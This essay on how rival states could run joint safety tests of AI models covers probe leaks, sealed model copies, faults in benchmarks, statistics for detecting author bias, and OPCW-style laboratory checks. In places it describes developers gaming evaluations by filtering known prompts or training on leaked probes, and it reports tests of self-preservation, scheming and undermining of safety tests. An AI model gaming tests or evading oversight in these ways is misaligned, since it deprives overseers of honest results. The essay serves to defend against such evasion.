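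From their arrival until the end of the second paper, leaders may not communicate with the contestants or with their own deputies, who look after the pupils. For the 2026 contest in Shanghai, the organisers scheduled the leaders to arrive and receive the shortlist on 10 July, at a site separate from the pupils' dormitories. The pupils and deputies were due on 13 July, and the leaders were to move to the deputies' hotel on 16 July, the day of the second paper. The organisers show the problems only to people they can keep away from the pupils. If a country sends no deputy, its leader has to stay with the deputies and cannot see the shortlist until the contest is over. Countries that take part remotely don't receive it at all.

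The isolation leaves a gap. Proposals for 2026 were due by 17 April, so a dishonest leader would have had almost three months to coach a team on the country's own problems. The regulations forbid this, but nobody supervises leaders at home. The damage is limited because more than 100 countries take part and the papers have six problems, so a country's own proposals seldom make up much of the exam. A probe panel could copy this by having the rivals write fewer of the probes. If each rival wrote 75 of the 600 and third states wrote the other 450, a rival that leaked all of its own probes would bring its model down only from 30% to 26%.

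The Olympiad's marking is also worth copying. Each solution earns a whole number of points up to seven. Each team's leader and deputy mark its scripts, coordinators from the host organisation mark them independently, and the two sides meet to agree on each score. If they can't, the dispute goes to the person in charge of that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury, which decides after hearing the chief coordinator's recommendation. For the host's own pupils, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem settle the marks instead of the coordinators, with help from the person in charge of that problem.

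In an AI test, each side would likewise grade the model's answers separately, under a scheme they had fixed in advance, before anyone compared marks. A state with its own model in the test would have no control over that model's grades. The last step, a jury vote on disputed marks, would not transfer well. One leader's interest in a disputed mark hardly matters in a jury of more than 100, but one state's interest could decide a vote among two rivals and a few third states.

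The stakes differ too. A leader who leaks a problem risks the team's disqualification to help it win a medal, and most mathematicians would not think that worthwhile. A government that expects sanctions or the loss of a market has much more reason to cheat.

### Freezing the model, and other ways out

An AI panel could isolate its authors as the Olympiad does, but for longer. Suppose a single test needs 200 new probes, and each takes two days to write and another day to review. That is 600 working days, or five weeks for a panel of 24. China already isolates the people who write its university entrance examination, the gaokao, keeping them under guard for weeks until the last paper is over. But specialists in hacking or pathogens are scarce, and few would accept five weeks without a telephone more than once.

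Isolating the model is easier than isolating the experts who write the probes. Before the panel writes anything, the developer would deposit a sealed copy of the model with its filters and instructions, and publish a fingerprint of the whole package. The tested state's experts could then read every probe, because nobody could change the deposited model. The test must run on that copy, since a developer running the test on its own servers could add a filter for the known prompts.

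Freezing the model means the panel has to write new probes for each test, because reviewers from both governments know the old ones. The result also covers only the frozen version, which a company that updates its model every month will have replaced before a five-week panel finishes.

A panel could instead use only authors from third states and let neither rival read the probes. Neither rival could then accuse the other of slanting the test, but the tested state would have to rely on outsiders. The probes might also be poor, because many of the people who know most about attacking a power grid work for the two rivals.

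Each rival could instead write half the probes without showing them to the other, and the custodian could run all of them on both an American and a Chinese model. An impossible task or a wrong answer key would then hurt the model from the author's own side as well. Probes slanted against the rival's model are harder to catch, because leaks can produce the same results. Suppose each model assists with 20% of the requests its own side wrote and 30% of those the rival wrote. Both models may truly assist with 30%, and each government may have leaked a third of its own probes to its developer. Or both may truly assist with 20%, and each side may have written probes that are harsh on the other's model. Probes from third states can separate these explanations. A rate of 30% on the neutral probes would point to leaks, and 20% would point to slant.

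The two states could also let reviewers inspect a random sample of the rival's probes, which the panel then retires. The table below compares these choices for a bank of 600 probes. The third column assumes that the model's true rate of assistance is 30%, that the limit is 25%, and that the tested state gives its developer every probe its experts have read.

| Choice | What the tested state's experts read before the test | Measured rate after the leak | Main drawback |
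|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, with a bank kept for later use | All 600 | 0% | The test is worthless |
| Authors isolated until the test ends | All 600 | 30%, if the isolation holds | Weeks of confinement for each test |
| Model frozen before writing starts | All 600 | 30% | New probes each time; the result covers one version |
| Third-state authors only | None | 30% | Less expertise; the tested state checks nothing |
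| Half from each rival, run on both models | Its own 300 | 15% overall, 30% on the rival's half | Nobody on the tested side has checked the rival's half |
| Half from each rival, with a sample inspected and retired | Its own 300 and the sample | The same | The rival has to replace the sample |

For an important test of one model, freezing the model first is the best choice because it allows a full review without giving the developer anything useful. This works better for a model that a company is about to release than for one already in use. For routine tests from a standing bank of probes, the panel could have third states write most of them, score each model only on probes its own side did not write, and let both rivals inspect samples.

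### Joint tests by the Network's members

The Network's members have tested AI models together three times. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean offices tried general-knowledge and language tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the early exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact" on results.

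The second, in February 2025, asked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The panel procedure only partly resembles the division of labour that Vij and colleagues describe. The members took 699 prompts from three existing sets, including MLCommons's AILuminate, rather than writing new ones. They translated the prompts into nine languages with help from native speakers, though some translations were incomplete. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and each institute then graded the answers in languages it knew. Japan and Australia repeated the runs in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the set-up affected the results.

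Repeated runs gave similar enough answers that the members used only one run. Human grading was less consistent. Some graders changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again, and the members had to add a "not applicable" category for answers that were neither acceptable nor unacceptable.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from chat to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Half of it covered fraud and leaks of personal information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Most of these came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and France supplied thirteen from an existing set. Singapore again ran the tests, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked its grading of the English answers.

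The members also had two other models grade the answers. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the human graders, but both were stricter in Mandarin. No institute from mainland China took part, so it is unclear whether Chinese graders would have agreed with the Network's graders or with the models. A panel with Chinese members could find out in a week by regrading the same answers.

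Britain, the European Union's AI Office and Australia ran the other half, on hacking, with two public benchmarks and two open-weight models. They agreed on one baseline set-up, then each varied something, such as the instructions or the tools. Few of these changes mattered. The choice of benchmark mattered by far the most. Both models did much worse on Cybench, which has 40 professional-level exercises, than on the 79 tasks of Intercode. Rivals who are short of time should therefore negotiate who picks the tasks before who runs them, although two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

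The published accounts also disagree about which model got worse when testers raised a setting that makes answers more random. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did and that Model F hardly changed, while UK AISI's summary reports the reverse. Partners can fix a mix-up like that with an e-mail, but between Washington and Beijing it could start a dispute about whose model had failed.

Participation varies even inside the Network. The United States was not named as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the hacking tests used a version of Cybench that its testing office had built.

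### When OpenAI and Anthropic swapped tests

Anthropic and OpenAI, as competing companies, have come closer to the position of rival states. In early summer 2025, they agreed to run their in-house tests on each other's public models. Each company wrote and ran its own probes without a joint panel, graded the answers and published its findings on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models. They covered flattery of users, help with misuse, self-preservation and the ability to undermine safety tests, with some safeguards outside the models switched off. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* summarises the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did about as well as its own models, but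 worried that people could misuse GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's Claude models followed the right instructions, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed, and found that Claude often declined to answer when it was unsure.

Outsiders could check little of either company's probes and grading, but they had some reasons to trust them. VentureBeat reported that o3 tested as better aligned than Claude, a result that a company trying to embarrass its competitor would not have published. The companies had also chosen different topics to test, and each found faults that the other's tests were not designed to find. Anthropic gave this as a reason for comparing results, since no single team can think of every useful scenario. It is also a good reason to recruit probe authors from several countries.

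The exchange didn't require much goodwill. In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. The companies could test each other's models because the models were on public sale and neither company had to hand over its probes in advance. Rival states could now test each other's released models in the same way, but they would get two one-sided results.

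On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported an attempt to give such testing a legal basis. The companies and their lawyers had discussed a binding agreement earlier in the year, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary of the report by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Each company would have had access only to the other's released models, and neither would have kept the other's data.

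Accounts of what happened next differ. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as ongoing, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, noted that nobody had presented the pact as complete. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned it at the contract stage for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence because his source was a podcast's summary of the coverage, but the word "neared" in The Information's headline fits his account better than it fits Mint's.

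Ehsan suggests two obstacles. A tester can use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, and a written warning from a competitor would expose the developer to liability if it released the model anyway. He quotes Elon Musk as saying that the liability "would be enormous". Governments would face a version of the second problem, because a state that joins a joint panel can't easily dismiss the panel's finding later. The panel is meant to make findings hard to dismiss, but this also gives governments a reason not to join.

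The promise not to keep data would also cause trouble between states. It protects the developer, but if the tester has deleted the answers, nobody can check a claim that the model failed. An encrypted record under a split key, as suggested for the enclave, would be a better way to protect the developer and allow such checks.

### Would a joint panel write only weak probes?

A panel of rivals might agree only on probes that embarrass nobody. The Network's record seems to support this. Its members mostly borrowed their tasks from public sets and reported results without naming the models. In *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the third exercise was mainly about improving methods, not ranking models. By contrast, the two companies, which wrote their tests separately, published pointed findings about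 named products.

But vetoes probably did not cause the Network's caution. Seah and colleagues attribute it to a shortage of ready-made tests for agents and suggest that participants in future exercises might write their own. The scientists were also on friendly terms and were studying methods, so they had little need for probes that could catch a dangerous model. National interests do conflict at the Olympiad, yet its exam papers are notoriously hard, partly because a simple majority is enough to choose them.

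A probe can also be both severe and uncontroversial. Neither Washington nor Beijing would defend a model that helped a lone attacker make a nerve agent, and a panel could test for that as severely as its chemists were able to. The panel would have to leave out questions about political narratives, but a test of dangerous abilities does not need them.

The objection holds for hacking. An American agency that knows of an unpublished flaw in widely used software won't write a probe about it for Chinese reviewers to read, and a Chinese agency would be just as reluctant. The joint bank will therefore contain nothing as advanced as either state's best work, and a model that passes may still be dangerous when experts use it. Both governments would keep running their own secret tests.

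Before sealing the bank, the panel can at least find out how weak its probes are by running a tenth of them on an open-weight model that has been trained not to refuse. That model should help with nearly every request it is able to fulfill. If it helps with only 40% of them, many of the probes are broken, too hard for the model, or too vague to draw out a dangerous answer.

The agreement could also let each rival add a few probes, say 30 of the 600, that nobody on the other side reviews. The custodian would have to run them on both sides' models and report their scores separately. The tested state could still call these probes slanted. But if its model did well on the reviewed probes and badly on the others, both governments would know that either the panel had been too lenient or the 30 were unfair, and they could open a few of the 30 to find out which.

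## Checking the probes for bias and faults

Even honest authors with careful reviewers write many faulty test items. In 2026 OpenAI and Epoch AI re-examined benchmarks that they had built or recommended, and in each one they judged about 30% or more of the items they examined to be faulty. A joint panel has no reason to expect better, so it needs ways to find faults before the test and to tell innocent faults from bias.

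### How many items are faulty

SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that CAISI ran on DeepSeek, consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model has to fix each bug, and its fix must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 with software engineers who reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, three engineers to each, and discarded the bad ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, covering the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

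Most of these faults were tests that rejected correct work. One test loads a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem statement never mentions, so a model that repairs the software correctly but chooses another name fails. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the rate in the whole benchmark must be lower. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, would be faulty, although three experts had approved each one.

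OpenAI advised developers to use a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks from 731. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true rate could be higher.

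FrontierMath, the set of unpublished mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for, is simpler to score because most answers are a number or a formula. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, after a human review, Epoch corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed another 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Together these made up 42% of the problems, all of which expert mathematicians had written and vetted.

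These are three famous benchmarks, and people may audit a benchmark because they already suspect it has faults. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent audit a broader set of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in tests of safety and alignment, the group most like a probe bank. About half of the faults in the safety group concerned scoring. When people checked 56 of the major findings by hand, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for all the major findings, about 19% of all the tasks would have a real major fault, not counting any that the agent missed.

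*Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, reports a lower rate, with 5.3% of 69,168 items removed from the Arabic benchmarks it used. The share ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% between benchmarks. The method could not detect faults in items that all the selected models answered correctly. Short questions with fixed answers probably have fewer faults than long tasks with software tools, so a panel's hacking tests are likely to have more.

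Faults can also make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. If a simulated break-in is impossible because a file is missing, every model fails it, so a dangerous model looks harmless. A safe model can look dangerous if the answer key counts a harmless reply as assistance. The tested state will complain about a faulty answer key but has good reason to keep quiet about an impossible task, so the testing state's experts have to look for impossible tasks themselves.

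### Cheap ways to find faults before sealing the bank

AI models can now do much of the search for faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports faults in two benchmarks that people had already reviewed, and puts the cost of having five models audit 50 complex tasks at under $15. At that price, auditing a bank of 600 tasks would cost less than $180, though experts still have to check what the models flag.

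Wang and colleagues ran their auditor on Anthropic's Claude, which is fine for public benchmarks, but a panel that did the same would be sending its secret probes to an American company. The panel should instead use two open-weight models as auditors, one American and one Chinese, run them on its own machines, and have its experts examine everything that either one flags. It should also give the auditors the records of trial runs. On eight benchmarks where Wang and colleagues tried both methods, an auditor that could see models' attempts at the tasks flagged major faults in more of the tasks than one that read only the task files, by 8.5 percentage points on average.

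Statistics can find faults that nobody notices by reading. Under item response theory, the method CAISI used to combine its benchmarks, a strong model should succeed more often than a weak one on every item. If strong models keep missing an item that weak ones get right, the answer key may well be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes a screening method based on this theory and reports that 81% of the items it flagged were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. The panel can use this method only after running its draft items on a good number of models.

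Errors in an answer key can expose a leak, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key has probably seen the key. Land looks for contamination this way. OpenAI had a similar clue when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its engineers had judged almost impossible. For a test of refusals, the panel could plant a few harmless requests that the bank marks as dangerous. A model whose developer had trained it on a stolen bank would refuse them, while a model that had not seen the bank would answer.

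Audits can be faulty too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports that a tool meant to restructure the sentences of each question left 57% to 93% of the questions on some benchmarks unchanged, because it searched for phrases they did not contain. The results of such a check will appear to show that rewording makes no difference, when most of the questions were never reworded. The panel should therefore slip a few probes with known faults into its own audit and see whether the auditors find them.

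### Reading a sample and retiring it

These checks do not reassure a tested state that has to trust the panel's results. Even if its own experts cannot read the whole bank, they can read a random sample. After the custodian seals the bank, the two states use their joint random number to draw the sample. Experts from both states read those probes, and the custodian then retires them.

Suppose the experts read 60 probes out of 600 and object to none. If *D* of the 600 were bad, the chance that the sample would miss them all is

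C(600 − D, 60) / C(600, 60).

The chance of a clean sample is 5.4% if 27 probes are bad and 4.9% if 28 are. A clean sample therefore rules out 28 bad probes at the usual 95% confidence level, but not 27. All 27 would be among the 540 probes that nobody on the tested side has read, and a test of 100 drawn from those 540 would contain five of them on average.

Five bad probes in a test of 100 can decide the result. Suppose the two states allow a model to fail at most 5% of the probes for some very dangerous class of request. If the answer key wrongly fails the model on all five bad probes, the model would reach the limit without misbehaving, and a single real failure would put it over. If draws average five bad probes, nearly four in ten would include six or more by chance, and a safe model would then break the agreement.

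Reading more probes helps, at a price. The last column assumes, as before, that each probe takes three working days to write and review.

| Probes read, none objectionable | Bad probes that could remain unread | Average number in a test of 100 | Working days to replace the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 600 | 27 of 540 | 5.0 | 180 |
| 150 of 600 | 10 of 450 | 2.2 | 450 |
| 300 of 600 | 4 of 300 | 1.3 | 900 |

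The tested state can do better with the same effort if it samples only the probes its rival wrote, because it doesn't need to check its own side's probes for slant against itself. Suppose each rival wrote 300 of the 600. If a sample of 60 from the rival's half contains no bad probes, at most 13 of the other 240 are bad, and a test of 100 probes, half from each rival, would contain fewer than three of them.

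These numbers assume that readers recognise every bad probe they see, but the record of SWE-bench Verified suggests that they miss some. If the experts notice only half of the bad probes they read, roughly twice as many could remain. Finding no faults in a sample should also make the panel a little suspicious. If 16% of the bank were faulty, the lowest rate that OpenAI's figures allow for SWE-bench Verified, the chance of finding no faults in 60 probes would be well under one in ten thousand. A clean sample would therefore suggest that either the panel is much better than most benchmark builders or its readers are missing faults. To find out which, the panel could have the experts attempt the probes and run a few models on them.

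The panel's third-state members could rule on objections to the sample, as they do for drafts. The two states should also agree in advance how many upheld objections will send the whole bank back to the authors, because if even one probe in the sample of 60 is bad, up to 43 of the other 540 could be too.

A clean sample is much stronger evidence against a large deliberate slant than against scattered mistakes. If the rival had slanted a tenth of the bank, the sample would contain about six slanted probes, and it would look clean only if the experts missed all of them.

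### How PISA looks for questions that favour one country

A question can have a correct answer key and clear wording and still work differently in one country than in others. Educational testers have studied this problem for decades, above all in PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs this test of 15-year-olds and reports that more than 760,000 of them in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. Governments whose students do badly have a motive to blame the questions, so the organisers screen each question in several ways.

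PISA's checks begin with national experts, who comment on the questions at several stages of drafting. OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* says that their comments led to revisions and guided the final selection. For the 2022 round, 68 national centres also rated the finished mathematics questions. On average they rated 81% as highly relevant to preparing pupils for life and only 2% as not relevant. A panel could collect similar ratings of whether each probe describes a real danger and whether it fits the specification. A government that had rated a probe highly relevant would find it awkward to dismiss it later.

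The next step is a field trial, in which pupils in the participating countries try the material before the main test. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* describes the sequence for the questionnaire that accompanies the test. International experts reviewed the new items, researchers piloted them in interviews with pupils, and the countries looked at them again. The organisers made the final selection only after the field trial. For probes, older models that nobody plans to test would take the pupils' place in the trial.

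The organisers make the last check statistically, using the results of the main test. PISA uses a form of item response theory that initially assigns each question one difficulty worldwide. Statisticians then check this difficulty against the results of each group of pupils, defined by country and language. If Finnish pupils miss a question far more often than their results on the rest of the test predict, the question is harder for them than for equally able pupils elsewhere. Testers call this *differential item functioning* (DIF).

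PISA seldom drops such a question. It usually gives the question a separate difficulty for that one group, so that it still helps to measure Finnish pupils but not to compare them with others. The questions that keep a common difficulty everywhere are the *anchors* that make results comparable between groups. In mathematics in 2022, more than 85% of the questions kept the common difficulty in 115 of the 125 groups. The worst case was reading in Viet Nam, where 34 of the 87 questions needed a separate difficulty, and the OECD concluded that it could not link Viet Nam's reading results strongly to the international scale.

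The annexes of the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* list the misfit for each group and the question difficulties by country and language, so a ministry that suspects bias can look for it without seeing any secret questions. A custodian could publish the same kind of table for probes, identified only by number and author group. Releasing the questions themselves uses up test material for PISA, as it does for a probe office. The OECD reports that when the organisers released some of the reading questions from the 2018 round, they had to reassemble the affected sets from the remaining questions.

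Copying PISA's statistics directly would cause two problems, though. PISA tests thousands of pupils in most countries, whereas a test between rivals may include only one model from each side, and one Chinese model is not enough to estimate how a probe behaves for Chinese models in general. The second problem is more serious. If a model from one country helps with nerve agents and no other model does, PISA's method would treat the nerve-agent probes as working differently for that country and give them a separate difficulty, which would hide the difference the test was meant to find. In a test between rivals, a person should review any probe that the statistics flag, and no probe should be removed automatically.

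### What translation does to a probe

Probes used in both English and Chinese need this kind of check more than most. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran about 100 models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. Some languages are harder for the models, so the researchers first had to remove that effect. They used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages, then checked which other items had become harder or easier than the anchors would predict.

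On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the general-knowledge items shifted significantly from the English version. The mathematics share was at least 34% in every language tested, including Chinese. The average shift changed the chance of a right answer by roughly 22 percentage points. In the general-knowledge set, questions on science and medicine kept their order of difficulty better than questions on business, the humanities or social science, which is mildly encouraging for a test about pathogens or chemistry.

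PISA and Dhar and colleagues use different thresholds, so the 48% is not directly comparable with PISA's figures. Dhar and colleagues also tested fairly small models (under 20 billion weights), and larger ones may cope better with translation. Still, PISA's questions go through country review and a field trial, unlike most ordinary translated benchmarks. A panel that skipped those steps could mistake a bad translation for a national weakness.

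### Does it matter who wrote the probe?

With one model from each side, the panel can look for bias by comparing results on all the probes from one group of authors with results on all those from another, but it can't do so probe by probe. The comparison can reveal an *author effect*, a difference in a model's results that depends on which side wrote the probes. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes the use of item response theory to detect such biases between families of models as still at an early stage.

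Suppose states A and B have each written 80 probes, matched in subject and difficulty, and the custodian runs all 160 on one model from each state.

| | Failures on 80 A-written probes | Failures on 80 B-written probes | Ratio of the odds of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's model | 24 (30%) | 10 (12.5%) | 3.0 |
| A's model | 14 (17.5%) | 12 (15%) | 1.2 |

Under the 25% limit used earlier, the verdict on B's model depends on which side wrote the probes. The model fails on A's probes, passes on B's, and passes overall with 21%.

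B's officials will point to the first row, where the odds that B's model fails are 24 to 56 on A-written probes and 10 to 70 on B-written ones. The first odds are three times the second, and taken alone, that gap is too large to blame on chance, at 2.6 times its standard error. But A may have written harder probes, so A's own model serves as a control. It also did slightly worse on A's probes, by a ratio of 1.2. Dividing 3.0 by 1.2 gives an author effect of about 2.5.

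Statisticians work with the logarithms of these ratios, because the errors are then easy to calculate. The difference is ln 3.0 − ln 1.2 = 0.91, and its standard error comes from the eight counts of failures and passes:

√(1/24 + 1/56 + 1/10 + 1/70 + 1/14 + 1/66 + 1/12 + 1/68) ≈ 0.60.

Dividing 0.91 by 0.60 gives about 1.5, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. If there were no author effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. The data fit any ratio between about 0.8 and 8, so they neither prove B's claim nor disprove it.

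The test was too small to settle the matter. If the author effect really is 0.91, a test with 80 probes from each side would detect it only about a third of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the standard error has to shrink until 0.91 is 2.8 times as large (1.96 plus 0.84 for the 80%), which takes

80 × 0.36 × (2.8 / 0.91)² ≈ 270

probes from each side. A bank in which each rival wrote 150 doesn't contain that many. The true requirement is probably somewhat lower, because the calculation treats all the results as independent although both models faced the same probes. Even so, the two states would do better to pool the results of several tests, and four of this size would be enough if the effect stayed the same.

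They should also agree beforehand on which comparisons to make. An official who tests for author effects in ten subjects separately, at the usual 5% significance threshold, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one even if none exist.

### A real author effect does not show who is at fault

Suppose four tests show beyond doubt that B's model does worse on A's probes than on the others. B will say that A slanted its probes, but the results are equally consistent with B's model having a weakness that only A's authors tested for.

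Suppose A's authors wrote twenty probes about attacks on power grid controllers and B's authors wrote only two, perhaps because B's ministry forbade its experts to describe such attacks, or because the experts knew that their model handled the subject badly. If the model really does help people attack power grids, A's probes worked, and the fault is in B's half of the bank. The same 24 failures could also come from A's authors writing in American slang, which leads B's model to misread dangerous requests as harmless. Or B's developer may have seen B's probes, as in the earlier example of leaks.

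School testers have met this problem. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models on 42,180 questions from American state tests to predict, from the wording alone, which ones would favour one group of pupils. Many of the predictive words belonged to minor topics that one group found harder but that the test was supposed to cover. The paper suggests that this may be why expert reviews of flagged questions are so often confusing or inconclusive.

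A panel can reduce the confusion by using the quotas and specification it has already agreed on. It should compare A's and B's probes only within one subject and one type of task, so that it doesn't compare twenty power-grid probes from one state with two from the other. If the effect disappears, the choice of subjects caused it, and the specification will show whether the subject belongs in the test. If the effect remains, specialists from third states can read the model's replies to some of A's probes. Slang in a probe matters much less if the model's reply would work in an attack. The dispute procedure covers the removal of individual faulty probes.

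### Running every probe on other countries' models

Running the probes on two models can show that A's and B's probes behave differently, but not which model is unusual. Adding a third model from neither side can show which one is. For example, the custodian could run the same 160 probes on a French model.

| Failures by the French model | Ratio | Which model is unusual | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
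| 22 on A's probes, 11 on B's | 2.4, close to B's model | A's | A's authors avoided their own model's weak points; A's developer has seen A's probes |
| 15 on A's probes, 12 on B's | 1.3, close to A's model | B's | A real weakness in B's model; A's authors aimed at it; B's developer has seen B's probes |

One extra model's results would be as noisy as the others', so the custodian should test as many models as it can. It could follow the example of CAISI, which fitted a single set of abilities and difficulties to 35 models and 16 benchmarks for its report on DeepSeek. With a few dozen models, the custodian could estimate the difficulty of every probe and have specialists examine those that only one country's models fail.

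Open-weight models suit this purpose, but independent ones are hard to find. Developers in third countries often start from an American or Chinese open-weight model and train it further, and the result may inherit the original's strengths and blind spots. The custodian should give more weight to companies that train from scratch, such as Mistral in France, but few of these exist outside the two rival states.

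Older models from both sides can be run on the draft probes early, but the models under test should be run on them only in the test itself. Otherwise, a state could find out which probes its model does badly on and veto them.

The agreement should then say what happens if the author effect is still unresolved. One workable rule is to publish separate scores for A-written, B-written and third-state probes, and to declare a violation only if the model exceeds the limit both overall and on the third-state probes. This protects B from a biased probe bank, but a weakness that only A's experts know how to find will not count as a violation, however dangerous it is, until third-state authors learn to write probes for it.

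## Running the test and confirming a bad result in more than one laboratory

Even well-designed probes can give a wrong result if the laboratory running them sets up the model badly, misgrades its answers or cheats. A tested state that distrusts its rival's laboratory has little reason to trust a single neutral one either. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, handles the same problem by having at least two laboratories analyse each sample and by examining all its laboratories under the same rules. Several of these laboratories belong to governments that accuse one another of breaking the chemical weapons ban.

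### How a chemical sample becomes a finding

The OPCW relies on *designated laboratories*, which are national laboratories that it has tested and approved to analyse samples. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW's Director-General certifies them and chooses which ones work on a case. When inspectors send a sample away, at least two designated laboratories must analyse it, and the inspection report must describe their equipment and methods.

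The inspected state can follow much of this. Its own staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, and it may observe the inspectors' work and attach written comments to the report. It may also keep a portion of every sample, so its own chemists can test the same material if it doubts the result. According to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, a summary from about 2014, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions, give one to the inspected state, use two on site and keep five for laboratories elsewhere.

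The state's right to be present during the analysis covers only work done on site. The OPCW does not publicly disclose which laboratories worked on a case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. This makes it harder for a government to pressure the chemists, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether a rival's laboratory took part.

Each laboratory receives three unmarked containers. One holds part of the real sample, the *blank* holds similar material with no banned chemical, and the *control* holds similar material to which the OPCW has added a known chemical. A laboratory that reports a nerve agent in the blank has contaminated equipment or has misread its data. If a laboratory misses the chemical in the control, its failure to find anything in the real sample can't be trusted.

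The OPCW rehearsed the procedure in early 2003 and reported the results in *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003). A laboratory in Singapore prepared an organic liquid to stand in for a real sample. While it was on its way to the Netherlands, OPCW chemists made blanks and controls that looked exactly like it. Laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States each received one vial of the sample, one of the blank and one of the control, and had fourteen days to report. All three identified the chemical in the control, reported nothing in the blank, and found the same banned chemical in the sample.

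One of the three laboratories also reported a second banned chemical, which it had detected only after heavily concentrating the sample. This was not necessarily a mistake, since a more sensitive analysis can detect smaller traces. The organisers had set a minimum concentration for reporting, between 1 and 10 parts per million. Without such a limit, two careful laboratories can appear to contradict each other.

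The rehearsal also exposed ordinary problems that would have been embarrassing in a real dispute. The American package took three days to get airport clearance, and the laboratories had not signed secrecy agreements.

After the sarin attack in Syria in August 2013, two OPCW-designated laboratories analysed tissue from a woman who had died, and both found that sarin had poisoned her, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Chemical Warfare Agents* (2026). Scientists at the German army's laboratory detected the poison by five methods and published their analysis in 2018, so other chemists could examine the reasoning.

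The OPCW's own examinations show that good laboratories make mistakes, which is why two are used. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) therefore claims too much when it says that the designated laboratories' findings "will always be scientifically accurate" because of the checks in place.

### How the OPCW examines its laboratories

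The OPCW holds two *proficiency tests* a year for laboratories that analyse environmental samples such as soil. OPCW (2026) gives the results of the fifty-eighth, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples, adding seven chemicals, and a Spanish one evaluated the answers. Neither competed, and each received the top grade for its work, so laboratories have a reason to volunteer.

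The evaluators aren't supposed to know whose answers they are marking. Under the OPCW's *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* (1998, since updated), each laboratory reports under a code number, deletes its analysts' names and writes in English, so that its language doesn't identify it. It must support each identification with at least two different techniques, and two instruments of nearly the same type do not count as different. It cannot correct its report after the deadline. The evaluating laboratory must also analyse the samples, so that it doesn't depend wholly on what the preparing laboratory says it put in. Participants can then comment on the preliminary evaluation.

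In the fifty-eighth test, a laboratory that identified all seven chemicals got an A, and one that identified six got a B. Twelve of the 25 regular participants earned an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. A Hungarian army laboratory named all seven chemicals correctly but got a D because its data did not prove any of them.

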